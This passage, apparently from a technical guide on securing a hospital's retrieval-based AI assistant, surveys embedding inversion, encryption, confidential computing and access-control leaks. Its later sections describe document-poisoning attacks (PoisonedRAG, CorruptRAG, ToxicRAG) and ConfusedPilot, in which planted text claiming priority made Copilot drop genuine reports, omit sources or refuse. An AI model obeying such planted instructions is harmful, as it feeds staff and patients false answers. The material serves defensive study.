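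*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSinvert, a method that does not require training a new inverter for each encoder. It searches for a text directly, using the encoder to score candidates. In tests on several encoders, it recovered key parts of the texts' meaning. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which needs no training and no known pairs of texts and vectors. A ready-made language model proposes sentences, and the attack uses them to refine a map between the vector spaces of the attacker's encoder and the target's. It still has to query the target's encoder.

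Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describes an attack that queries the encoder only during training. The model starts from blanks, fills in every position at once, and refines the whole text over eight passes. It got 81.3 percent of tokens right, or about 26 out of 32. Once the model is trained, limiting how fast outsiders can query the encoder would not interrupt the attack.

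Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that stolen vectors may expose the data even if the thief does not know which encoder the hospital uses. Their method, vec2vec, translates vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one, without matching pairs or any access to the unknown encoder. This works because different encoders arrange texts in similar patterns. vec2vec is trained to produce vectors that resemble the known encoder's output, preserve the distances between the original vectors, and return to roughly their original values when translated back.

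vec2vec needs a large haul of vectors. With 50,000 from the unknown encoder, the translation landed closest to the correct match among 8,192 candidates 81 percent of the time. With 10,000, it did so 1 percent of the time. For the best pair of encoders, reconstructions from the translated vectors revealed something about 80 percent of 50 test emails, according to a language model that acted as judge.

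Information was harder to recover from the vectors of medical records. Jha and colleagues ranked 2,673 disease descriptions by their closeness to each record's translated vector. When the two encoders came from different base models, the top ten included a correct description for 9 to 36 percent of records, compared with 3 to 20 percent without translation.

| Method | What the attacker needs besides the vectors | Encoder | Text | Recovery |
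|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | Millions of training texts; encoder queries | GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92% exact |
| Vec2Text | The same | text-embedding-ada-002 | About 81 tokens | 8% exact |
| Vec2Text, five rounds | The same | text-embedding-3-small | 60 to 80 characters | 24.5% exact (general instructions) |
| ALGEN | 1,000 known pairs | text-embedding-ada-002 | Sentences | Rouge-L of 41 |
| vec2vec | Tens of thousands of vectors; no encoder access | Several open encoders | Emails | Some information from up to 80% |
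| Masked diffusion | 2 million training texts; no queries during the attack | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 32 tokens | 81.3% of tokens |

The last column mixes several measures, so its values can't be used to rank the methods. For example, an 81.3 percent token score is a much weaker result than recovering 92 percent of texts exactly.

### Defences that alter the vectors

The hospital could change its vectors slightly before storing them, to try to make the text harder to reconstruct without making search worse. The simplest change is to add random noise. Morris and colleagues replaced each vector *v* with *v* + λε, where ε is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and λ sets the amount of noise. They measured text recovery with BLEU (0 to 100), which counts short word sequences shared by two texts, and search quality with nDCG@10 (0 to 1), which scores the ranking of the first ten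 results.

| Defence | Recovery before | After | Search before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, λ = 0.001 | BLEU 80.4 | 72.3 | nDCG@10 0.302 | 0.302 |
| Noise, λ = 0.01 | BLEU 80.4 | 10.3 | nDCG@10 0.302 | 0.296 |
| Noise, λ = 0.1 | BLEU 80.4 | 0.1 | nDCG@10 0.302 | 0.002 |
| 8-bit rounding, ArguAna dataset | BLEU 59.1 | 19.0 | nDCG@10 0.281 | 0.281 |
| 8-bit rounding, Quora dataset | BLEU 35.9 | 27.3 | nDCG@10 0.844 | 0.844 |
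| DPForward | Token F1 98.2 | 21.7 | Question retrieval 96.9% | 48.9% |
| Eguard | Token F1 98.2 | 3.6 | Question retrieval 96.9% | 96.7% |

The useful range of noise is narrow. GTR-base's vectors have length 1, and noise added to all 768 numbers in a vector has a typical length of about 28λ. At λ = 0.01 the noise is about a quarter as long as the vector, and at λ = 0.1 it is nearly three times as long, so search fails.

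Noise at λ = 0.01 looks like an excellent defence, but Morris and colleagues had trained their attack on vectors without noise. The ALGEN attack withstood noise much better, with its Rouge-L score falling only from 37.4 to 34.4 for the same encoder and the same λ. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trains a model to remove the noise, using only noisy vectors. Success against a fixed attack was a poor guide to success against an attacker who adapts, as it was for the prompt-injection defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

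Rounding is easier to apply because there is no noise level to tune. Seputis and colleagues scaled and rounded each vector's entries to 8-bit whole numbers. Search performance barely changed on all five datasets, while text recovery fell by about a quarter on Quora's short questions and by more than half on the other four. Rounding also cuts storage to about a quarter if the original numbers take 32 bits each, so the hospital has little reason not to use it. But Seputis and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about the rounding could train on rounded vectors and regain some of the lost accuracy.

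Secretly reordering each vector's entries would not change search results if the hospital reordered its queries the same way. Chen, Xu and Bjerva tested this too, and ALGEN's score with GTR-base fell only to 31.0. Reordering is a linear change, so *W* can be fitted to the known pairs to undo it.

Differential privacy adds noise calculated to limit how confidently an observer can tell one text from another. By Chen, Xu and Bjerva's figures, the two differential-privacy methods they tested stopped the ALGEN attack, which scored between 10.9 and 13.4, about the same as the 12.4 for random vectors. They nevertheless conclude that no defence they tried was effective. They report that classification accuracy hardly changed at the weakest privacy setting, but they did not test search. DPForward, a different differential-privacy method, nearly halved the accuracy of question retrieval in tests reported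 in *Eguard* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026).

Eguard trains a 24-layer network to transform each embedding before storage. The network learns to reduce the mutual information between the new vector and the original text (how much one reveals about the other) while still performing well on the task the vectors are for. In the table's test, with the T5 encoder, retrieval performance fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Using a larger model, such as Llama 3, did not help the attacker, and token F1 stayed near 4 on a sentiment dataset. Protection and accuracy both fell when Liu and colleagues used the network with an encoder it had not been trained on.

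This is the best reported combination of privacy and usefulness, but question retrieval is a narrower test than ranking thousands of hospital documents. Training also cannot remove one weakness. Search works only if similar texts have protected vectors that are close together, so an attacker who can run the same transformation can embed "Anna Berg has hepatitis C" and check whether any stored vector is unusually close. The hospital would have to keep the transformation network secret, like an encryption key. Encrypting the vectors themselves is an alternative, but it has its own drawbacks.

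### When the thief needs inversion at all

All these experiments start with the vectors already in the attacker's hands, so they do not show how often attackers obtain them, whether through an exposed database or a stolen backup. If the hospital's database stores each passage next to its embedding, as many do, the attacker can read the text directly, and adding noise to the vectors or rounding them would not protect it.

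Inversion matters more when the hospital keeps embeddings and documents apart. For example, it might keep the documents on its own machines and send only embeddings to an outside search service, which returns the number of the matching document. Anyone who controls that service could try to reconstruct patient letters without access to the documents. The hospital should therefore choose the service as carefully as if it were sending the letters themselves.

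Elaasar and Lopes point out that an organization may keep only embeddings to comply with a policy of holding less personal data, without realizing that the text can be recovered from them. If a patient asks the hospital to erase a letter, the hospital also has to erase the letter's vectors from the index, the caches and the backups.

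## Measured costs and limits of encrypting stored AI data

If vectors need as much protection as letters, the hospital will want to encrypt both. The assistant needs the key every time it answers a question, so the benefit of encryption depends on which program holds the key and who can send that program commands.

### What the assistant stores

The documents and their vectors are the obvious targets. The database also keeps metadata, such as patient numbers, file names and access labels, which often stays readable because searches filter on it. Conversation logs contain the staff's questions and the assistant's answers, including passages copied from the letters. The inference server may also save the numbers it computed while processing a long document, to avoid processing it again. This cached model state comes from patients' text and deserves the same protection. Its timing can also reveal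 information to other users, which is a separate risk. The model's weights matter mainly to whoever owns the model, unless the hospital has trained it on patient records.

The table compares how well five forms of encryption protect against four types of thief. The last type has a credential that allows the same searching and decryption as the retriever.

| Scheme | Stolen disk | Leaked backup | Dishonest database operator | Stolen application credential |
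|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk encryption | Protects everything | Protects only if the backup has its own encryption | No protection | No protection |
| Application encrypts documents; keys kept elsewhere | Protects text, not vectors | Protects text, not vectors | Protects text, not vectors | No protection, but separate tenant keys can limit the loss |
| Distance-preserving encryption of vectors | Hides the numbers, not the distances | Hides the numbers, not the distances | Also reveals which records each search returns | No protection |
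| Homomorphic encryption of vectors | Protects vectors | Protects vectors | Protects vectors and questions; may reveal which groups a search opens | No protection |
| Confidential computing | Needs disk encryption too | Needs backup encryption too | Protects, except against physical attacks | No protection |

With disk encryption, the operating system decrypts each block as the database reads it, so a backup exported by the running database is plain text. No scheme helps in the last column, because the system decrypts the data for an attacker who requests it with the retriever's credential.

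### One key per tenant

Suppose a company runs the assistant for the hospital and 200 clinics on shared servers. It can give each tenant its own key through envelope encryption, which encrypts the data with one key and that key with a second.

1. The application generates a random data key and encrypts a letter with it.
2. A key-management service encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with the hospital's master key.
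3. The application stores the letter next to the wrapped key and erases the plain data key from memory.
4. To read the letter, the application sends the wrapped key back. The service checks the application's permission and returns the plain data key.

The master key stays inside the service, usually in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without exporting them. A thief who copies the whole database therefore gets no usable key. The service can also log every request, so somebody may notice if one credential suddenly unwraps 50,000 keys. Applications often keep data keys in memory for a while to save time, but the log then misses some uses of those keys, and an intruder could find them in memory.

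Rotation means replacing keys at intervals. The service creates a new master key, unwraps each data key with the old one and wraps it again with the new one. For a million letters with 32-byte data keys, the service processes 32 megabytes of keys and leaves the encrypted letters unchanged. The company must keep the old master key until the last backup that depends on it expires, and a thief who has both that key and an old backup can still read the letters in the backup. If a data key leaks, the company has to encrypt the letter again under a new one.

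Destroying a key can delete data that is otherwise hard to reach. If the hospital leaves, the company destroys the hospital's master key, and every letter encrypted under it becomes unreadable, including the copies in old backups. This works only if no copy of the master key or the unencrypted data keys survives and no log or cache holds the unencrypted text. Erasing one patient's records this way requires a separate key for that patient. Destroying a key by accident is just as permanent, which is a good reason to have a waiting period before destruction.

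This scheme works poorly for vectors because a search compares the question's vector with many stored ones. A database that uses ordinary encryption must therefore decrypt its index in memory, where a dishonest operator can read it. The hospital can either search the vectors in encrypted form or hide the memory from the operator.

### Searching by distance

Fuchsbauer, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Distance-Comparison-Preserving Symmetric Encryption*, proposed a cheap way to search encrypted vectors, called scale-and-perturb. It encrypts a vector *v* as

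*v*′ = *s* *v* + λ

where *s* is a secret number and λ is a small random vector, different each time. The server can compare distances between encrypted vectors almost as if they were the originals.

In *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption*, Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026) use noise of length at most 3*s*β/8 for a stored vector and *s*β/8 for a question, where β sets the strength. After division by *s*, the noise can change the distance between a question and a letter by at most β/2. So if letter A is closer to the question than letter B by more than β, it stays closer after encryption. Letters with a smaller gap may change places.

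Ye and colleagues chose the larger noise for stored vectors to hide how the hospital's letters relate to one another, but it does so only partly. By the same arithmetic, the noise can change the distance between two stored vectors by at most 3β/4, so the order of two such distances stays the same whenever they differ by more than 1.5β. At the paper's setting of β = 0.2, that threshold is 0.3, while vectors of length 1 can be up to 2 apart, so the server can still tell many close pairs from distant ones. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Range Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026), which builds on scale-and-perturb, acknowledges that the method hides neither the distances between encrypted vectors nor their approximate order.

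The secret *s* adds little protection when all the original vectors have length 1, as GTR-base's do, because the average length of the encrypted vectors is then very nearly *s*. The remaining protection is noise about 7.5 percent as long as the vector. In Ye and colleagues' test, this was enough to cut Vec2Text's BLEU score from 83.0 to 12.4, but they describe no attack adapted to the encryption. The ALGEN attack still worked with noise more than three times as large, and the matrix it fits to known pairs would undo the scaling too. *SHARD* (2026) found that an attacker with enough known pairs could also recover a secret rotation of the vectors.

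Fuchsbauer and colleagues proved that their scheme resists one form of membership inference, in which an attacker tests whether a particular item is in the database. They also proved that it resists attacks that look for frequent values when the data are independent and normally distributed. Embeddings of hospital letters cluster by subject, so the second proof does not directly cover them.

The method is attractive because it is fast. Ye and colleagues encrypted 2,339 vectors of 768 numbers per second, and each encrypted vector is hardly larger than the original. They also add noise to the question, which creates more overhead because the right letters may drop down the ranking. To be sure of getting the best 5 of 100,000 vectors, the hospital would have to fetch 58 at the weaker setting and 258 at the stronger one.

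### What the results reveal

A server can learn about the letters without looking at the vectors at all. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, assumed an operator who sees only the identifiers of the records that each search returns. Their attack, SAGE, links records that appear together. If *Q*ₐ is the set of searches that returned record *a*, the strength of the link between *a* and *b* is

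|*Q*ₐ ∩ *Q*_b| / |*Q*ₐ ∪ *Q*_b|

If three searches returned at least one of two letters, and two of those searches returned both, the letters have a link of 2/3. Cardiology letters tend to appear together, so the links form groups. The operator needs some outside knowledge to name the groups.

After 2,000 searches, an operator who knew the subjects of 1 percent of the records could correctly label 84.3 percent of news articles, which had 4 possible subjects, and 47.0 percent of medical questions, which had 21. An operator who knew only how common each subject was labeled 7.3 percent of the medical questions correctly, less than the 9.6 percent achieved by always guessing the most common subject. Each search returned 100 records, far more than most assistants need, and SAGE was less accurate when searches returned fewer records.

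Stronger scale-and-perturb noise did not weaken the attack. Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.02 to 1.6 in Quiver, a search system that uses this encryption. Searches then found only 69 to 77 percent of the true top 100 results, depending on the dataset, down from about 99 percent. SAGE's accuracy on the medical questions was 46.9 percent at the stronger setting, compared with 47.0 percent for exact search without encryption. But periodically changing the records' identifiers weakened the attack, provided the operator could not link the old identifiers to the new ones.

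### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply numbers without decrypting them. In CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic, one ciphertext holds many numbers in slots, and the server can also rotate the numbers through the slots. These operations are enough to compute an inner product, which measures similarity for vectors of length 1. The table shows the hidden contents at each step for two vectors of four numbers.

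| Step | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted question | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Encrypted letter | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Multiply slot by slot | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Add a copy rotated by two slots | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Add a copy rotated by one slot | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Every slot now holds the inner product, 7, but only the hospital has the key to read it. The encryption allows only a limited number of multiplications, so designers keep the calculation short.

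Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, searched 1.39 billion image vectors without scoring them all. The server first scores the encrypted query against about 1,000 large groups. The client decrypts these scores and tells the server which 16 scored best, and the server scores the roughly 18,000 smaller groups within them. The client then picks 32 or 64 of these smaller groups, and the server scores the 45,000 to 90,000 vectors inside. To save time, the system also shrinks each vector from 512 numbers to 256 or 128.

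| Collection | Numbers per vector | Small groups opened | Correct answer in top 10 | Time per query | Encrypted storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 billion | 128 | 32 | 78.0% | 1.8 s | 71 TB |
| 1.39 billion | 128 | 64 | 79.2% | 2.7 s | 71 TB |
| 1.39 billion | 256 | 32 | 85.3% | 4.0 s | 142 TB |
| 1.39 billion | 256 | 64 | 90.0% | 6.1 s | 142 TB |
| 1 billion, simpler vectors | 96, padded to 128 | 64 | 90.5% | 2.3 s | Not reported |

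The encryption itself barely reduced accuracy. An unencrypted search of the larger collection with all 512 numbers and 64 groups scored 91.0 percent. Storage is the bigger problem, since the original vectors would take about 2.8 TB at 32 bits per number, and the encrypted ones need 25 to 50 times as much.

Isozaki and colleagues calculated these storage figures without building the full encrypted database. Their prototype stored the vectors unencrypted and encrypted the ones each query needed. The times in the table cover loading and scoring vectors that were already encrypted, and exclude network delay and decryption by the client. Encrypting the vectors during the query took roughly 3.5 times as long.

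This search also reveals which groups the client opens. An observer who watched 10,000 queries could identify 72 percent of each large group's nearest neighbours. Adding random decoy groups to each request failed when somebody repeated a question, because only the real groups appeared every time. Fixed decoys, which always accompany the same real group, cut the share of neighbours identified to about 2 percent, but the client had to fetch more data.

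A smaller collection can be searched in full, without dividing it into groups. Isozaki and colleagues scanned 16,384 encrypted vectors in 0.32 seconds and 32,768 in 1.20 seconds. A full scan processes every vector, so it doesn't reveal which ones matched. A hospital department with a few thousand policy passages could run such a scan today.

But the hospital must then fetch the matching passage, and an ordinary request would reveal which one. Private information retrieval hides the choice. In one form, the client sends an encrypted list with a 1 for the wanted document and a 0 for every other. The server multiplies each document by its entry and adds up the results, so only the wanted document remains. It must process every document, because skipping one would show that the client did not want it. *GoldenRetriever* (2026) combines search and selection in a single encrypted exchange. It returns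 documents above a similarity threshold, which was much faster than ranking them under encryption. SAGE does not work against schemes that hide which records a search retrieves, but Zhang and colleagues point out that these schemes have higher computation, communication or deployment overhead.

### Hiding memory from the machine's operator

Language models are too large for these methods to be practical on the hospital's inference server, so the model has to process unencrypted text somewhere. Confidential computing tries to protect the text there. Intel's TDX encrypts a whole virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. Nvidia's version extends the protection to its GPUs and encrypts the traffic between them and the processor.

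The operator could still load spying software into the encrypted memory, so a hospital that rents a server can make its key-management service depend on attestation, the hardware's signed statement of what it has loaded:

1. The processor measures the software as the virtual machine starts, by computing a hash of it.
2. The processor signs the measurement, and the GPU supplies a signed report of its own.
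3. The hospital's key service checks both signatures back to the manufacturers and compares the measurement with that of the software the hospital approved.
4. If everything matches, the service sends the key for the patient documents, encrypted so that only that virtual machine can read it.

A changed program gets no key because its hash is different, but an approved retriever still gets one when someone controls it with a stolen credential.

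### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a full design of this kind, for requests too demanding for the model on a user's phone. The phone encrypts each request directly to a few servers whose attested software appears in a public log. The load balancers in between have no key to decrypt it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is valid without identifying the user. An attacker who took over one server therefore could not steer a chosen person's requests to it.

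The servers have no remote shell and no general logging, so even an engineer dealing with an outage has no built-in way to look at a request. The server deletes the user's data after replying. Its security chip also creates a new random key for the data disk at every restart and never saves the old one, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable, just as a tenant's data does when its key is destroyed.

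This is Apple's own account, though outside researchers can compare the software images Apple publishes with the log. Trail of Bits, a security firm, praised parts of the design in *PCC* (2024) but objected that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what users can be sure of. Publishing the software does not fully resolve this, because users still have to rely on Apple's hardware and certificates to confirm that a server runs it.

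Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version that runs on Google's servers with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Attestation for components that could leak user data depends on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of every machine in the fleet.

The hospital could copy much of this for its inference server, which can delete each question after answering it. It can't do the same for the document store, which needs long-lasting keys because it has to keep the letters for years.

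### What confidential inference costs

Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8 percent on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the newer B200 by running the same work on the same machine with confidential computing on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, so their test is not independent, but they also report the bad results.

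| B200 set-up | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard server software | 34 to 39% |
| One GPU, patched software, ten mixes of input and output length | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Four GPUs, patched, long answers | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, patched, long answers | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, patched, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10 to 13% |

The delay comes from communication with the GPU, while the arithmetic inside it hardly slows down. Each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and one common server program issued about 185 commands for every step of generating text. That added 2.28 milliseconds to a step of 4.51 milliseconds. In a synthetic test, bundling all of a step's commands into one cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Communication also caused the heavy losses on one GPU, because the standard software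 had to wait for each token to travel back through the encrypted link before continuing. The patch moved this wait into the background.

Encrypted traffic between GPUs adds overhead that patches cannot remove. This overhead is highest while the model processes its input, so it most affects requests with long inputs and short answers, such as those a document assistant receives. If the hospital's model needs eight GPUs, the hospital should expect a performance loss nearer to 14 percent than to 3. A model that fits on one GPU avoids this traffic.

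Loading a model is also slower. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, data moved from the processor to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6. At those rates, 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 29 seconds to load instead of 2, which matters if the server often switches models. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection holds.

### Attacks by someone with the machine in hand

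In 2025, three attacks showed that physical access can defeat this protection. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on older Intel servers, and TEE.fail extended WireTap to current ones, according to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment that costs under $1,000, compared with earlier estimates of around $170,000 for such an attack. The attacker needs access to the server's memory hardware and control of its operating system.

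The encryption between the processor and its memory failed. Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from an Intel machine that counted as fully up to date, and signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a current AMD processor. With the Intel keys, they could sign false attestations for any computer. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running a model with no protection. A hospital that relied on such an attestation would release its keys to a machine whose operator could read everything.

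Both processor makers replied that their products do not promise to stop physical attacks. AMD plans no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors.

The makers' position matches their documentation, but it leaves a gap for customers who chose confidential computing because they did not trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only processors known to be in one. Apple's list of machines serves a similar purpose, and its second manufacturer's signature means a forged Intel statement alone should not be enough.

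Confidential computing still gives the hospital a strong defence against a remote intruder or a curious administrator at a large cloud company, but it is a poor reason to send patient letters to an unknown provider, whose staff could physically open the server.

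## Experiments on access control in shared retrieval

Because the retriever can decrypt every letter, the hospital needs separate checks on which passages each staff member may see and who may add passages.

### How copying loses permissions

In the document store, a psychiatric letter has a list of people who may open it. To copy the letter into the vector database, an ingestion program splits it into passages, computes an embedding for each one and stores the results. The program often runs under an account that can read every file. If it doesn't copy the access list along with the text, the passages are stored without restrictions. If it does, the copy goes out of date as soon as the hospital changes the original list.

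*SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy risks in retrieval, adds two human causes. Staff put personal details into files without realizing that the assistant will later index them, and they can accidentally change a document's labels. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that permissions on the original text do not protect its vector. The vector database therefore needs its own permissions, and the list that links each vector to its document needs separate protection.

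A search ranks passages by relevance, regardless of who is asking, so it can return passages the user isn't allowed to see. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) set up three fictional tenants with 100 documents each and sent 300 questions from one tenant's user about another tenant's material. Without a permission check, 98 to 100 percent of the questions returned at least one forbidden passage, but with a check, none did. The 90 prompt injections they tried also failed to bypass the check, because it ran before any text reached the model. The check added about 19 milliseconds to answers that took several seconds.

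The result of zero leaks was close to guaranteed, because Arceo and Narsing assume that the login system identifies users correctly, that nobody can alter the ownership labels and that the database applies its filters correctly. They also exclude leaks through timing. Their more informative result is how reliably an ordinary search leaks data without permission checks.

### Four ways to separate the passages

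| Design | How it works | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One index per tenant | Each tenant's vectors have their own index | A copy of each shared passage for every tenant that uses it | The application opens the wrong index |
| Namespaces in a shared index | The database searches only the partition that the request names | Awkward for passages that several groups share | The application names the wrong partition |
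| Filter before the search | The database selects the permitted passages and compares the question only with those | Slow if many passages are permitted | Access labels are wrong or out of date |
| Filter after the search | The database searches everything and then removes forbidden passages | Too few results, or a longer search | Hidden passages affect the number or timing of results |

According to *Curator* (2024), major vector databases check permissions during the search, so they can stop once they have enough permitted passages.

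Separate databases can also have separate passwords, which limits what one stolen password opens. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) reports a test in which 35 attacks on the credentials of such databases compromised two of them.

*Trans-RAG* (2026) adds a safeguard against opening the wrong index: each organization transforms its vectors with its own secret key. Searching one organization's 100,000 documents with another's key reduced search quality (nDCG@10) from 0.407 to 0.037, no better than random. The experiment did not test attempts to undo the transformation.

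### A top-10 search that returns three passages

Suppose a ward nurse asks about a patient's pain medication. The database finds the ten nearest passages, of which three are ward notes and seven are psychiatric notes that the nurse is not allowed to read. A filter applied after the search removes the seven and leaves three. Many more permitted passages may be ranked lower, but the search stopped at ten.

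Suppose a nurse may read 5 percent of all passages, and permissions are unrelated to the subject of the query. A top-10 search then returns an average of 0.5 passages the nurse may read, and about 60 percent of the time it returns none (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The database would have to fetch 200 passages to expect ten permitted ones. *Generalized Range Filtering Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) describes a method from Milvus that doubles the number of results fetched until enough pass the filter. In this example, it would typically run six searches, for 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 passages.

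Missing results also reveal information. If the assistant always looks for ten passages and cites three, the nurse can infer that seven hidden passages closely match the question. The nurse might therefore learn something about the psychiatric notes, without seeing them, by asking a question that names a diagnosis. Fetching more passages hides the gap, but the nurse may be able to measure the time the extra searches take.

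In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) used query timing to recover hidden data from PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They created a table of one million fictional patients and logged in as a doctor who could see only one clinic's patients. For speed, PostgreSQL may search an index before it applies the access rule, so a query that matches hidden rows takes slightly longer. They recovered 99.99 percent of the table's social security numbers from these delays alone, using about 40 million queries over two and a half hours. In a second test, they combined known lists of numbers, ages and postcodes into complete records for 100,000 patients without an error.

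The conditions favoured the attacker, who could send unlimited database queries against data that fitted in memory. The test used ordinary columns, not vectors, but the same access rules protect vectors in pgvector, PostgreSQL's extension for vector search. Disk encryption made no difference to the timing.

Espiritu and Cash fixed the leak by sorting each index by clinic first and rewriting the access rule so that PostgreSQL could use that order. The attacker's accuracy fell to about 50 percent, the same as guessing. With only one of the two changes, it stayed at 100 percent. The fix doesn't suit rules too complex to express as a sort order, and it slows searches by staff with access to every clinic.

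Researchers found another leak in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two keyword search systems. These systems score a visible document partly by how common its words are in the whole collection, so hidden documents change the score. This matters to a hospital whose retriever combines keyword and vector search. Separate indexes would give each tenant its own word counts.

Some designs add random noise to the ranking to limit what one account can learn. Burnat (2026) found in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* that leakage grows with the square root of the number of cooperating accounts. Nine accounts on the same index would therefore together learn about three times the limit for one account.

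### What filtering costs in time, storage and missed passages

*Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) defines recall as the share of the true nearest permitted items that a search returns. Filtering after the search can be secure but still have very low recall. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many passages as they needed, yet recall for the top five fell from 1.000 in a collection of 100 passages to 0.100 in one of 1,000 and 0.002 in one of 50,000.

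A deeper search restores recall but takes longer. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, model this with a factor

λ = *N* / *n* (rounded up)

where *N* is the number of passages in the index and *n* is the number the user may read. The search has to consider about λ times as many candidates. For a nurse who may read 50,000 of a million passages, that is 20 times as many.

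Filtering before the search had perfect recall in *JAG* (2026), but it was usually too slow to fit on the paper's speed charts. *Revisiting Filtered ANN Benchmarks* (2026) explains that the database has no index for the subset a user may read, so it often compares the question with every passage in that subset. Such a scan is fine for a small subset, and Han and colleagues found it faster than an index for small groups. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) found that filtering after the search may be best when most items pass the filter. The hospital might scan the few hundred passages open to one specialist team, and use filtering after the search for guidelines that nearly everyone may read.

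*HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) measured how much storage separate indexes need in pgvector, using a million Wikipedia passages, 1,000 users and 100 roles. The table gives storage as a multiple of what one shared index needs.

| Pattern of permissions | Passages an average user may read | One index per role | One index per combination of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× |
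| Random, up to 3 roles | 5.4% | 3.8× | 74.9× |
| Job-based, up to 3 roles | 12.8% | 7.0× | 134× |
| Job-based, up to 9 roles | 28.5% | 7.0× | 408× |

An index for every combination of roles was only slightly faster than one per role, so the extra storage would rarely be justified. HoneyBee copies only some passages into extra indexes. When permissions followed the hierarchy, it answered up to six times as fast as filtering after the search and used 1.4 times the storage. When permissions were random, it was only 1.3 times as fast and used 1.9 times the storage. In their own tests, Han and colleagues' system was about 9 to 43 times as fast as HoneyBee when each user had one role.

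The company that serves the hospital and 200 clinics can apply these results. Its tenants share few documents, so a separate index for each wastes little space. Inside the hospital, where staff share many documents, filtering before or during the search makes more sense than an index for every job.

### Planted documents

A permission filter limits which documents people can read, but an attacker may want to change the content they receive. The attack in *PoisonedRAG* (2024) added only five texts for each target question to a collection of 2,681,468 genuine texts, and the model then gave the attacker's answer to 97 percent of the target questions. A large collection offers little protection because a planted text that closely resembles the question competes only with the few genuine texts on the same subject. Rewording the question and flagging statistically unusual text were both insufficient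 defences.

CorruptRAG, a later attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), plants only one text per question and outperformed earlier attacks in its designers' tests. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also uses one document per target. It presents the false answer as an update to existing knowledge, so the document contains no direct instruction for a detector to find. The attacker also doesn't need to query the victim's system.

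All three attacks use texts written for particular questions, so the 97 percent does not mean that five documents would corrupt nearly every answer. The attacker also needs a way to add documents. *ShieldRAG* (2026), which proposes a defence, considers such access realistic for open or loosely managed sources. The hospital's store accepts letters from other clinics, and a false letter about a common drug might match many questions.

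Permission filters don't stop a planted false letter from changing the pharmacist's answers, since the pharmacist is allowed to read it. Separate tenant indexes limit the damage, because a letter planted in one clinic's index cannot change another clinic's answers.

### ConfusedPilot and documents that outlive deletion

RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, tested whether an employee could corrupt the answers of Copilot for Microsoft 365, a workplace assistant, by planting documents. In their example, a false sales report failed on its own because Copilot presented it alongside the genuine one. When the attacker added text stating that the false report took priority over other documents, Copilot left out the genuine report. Other planted text made Copilot omit its sources or refuse to answer. The attacker needed only to share a document with the victim.

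The first false answers appeared 74 seconds after the researchers added one false document to 100 genuine ones. With 50 false documents and 500 genuine ones, the delay was 406 seconds.

Deletions also took time to take effect. Copilot kept using a deleted confidential document for an average of 164 seconds. If the owner kept the document and deleted only the confidential text, the text stayed in Copilot's answers for 183 seconds. RoyChowdhury and colleagues trace this to the index, which Copilot updated at intervals and searched without checking whether the original still existed. A document shared by mistake can therefore leak even if the owner corrects the mistake before anyone opens it.

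These delays are for one product in 2024. Even a few minutes can cause harm, because an employee can save a false answer in a new document, which Copilot then indexes. The falsehood remains after the attacker deletes the original document.

### Data hidden inside embeddings

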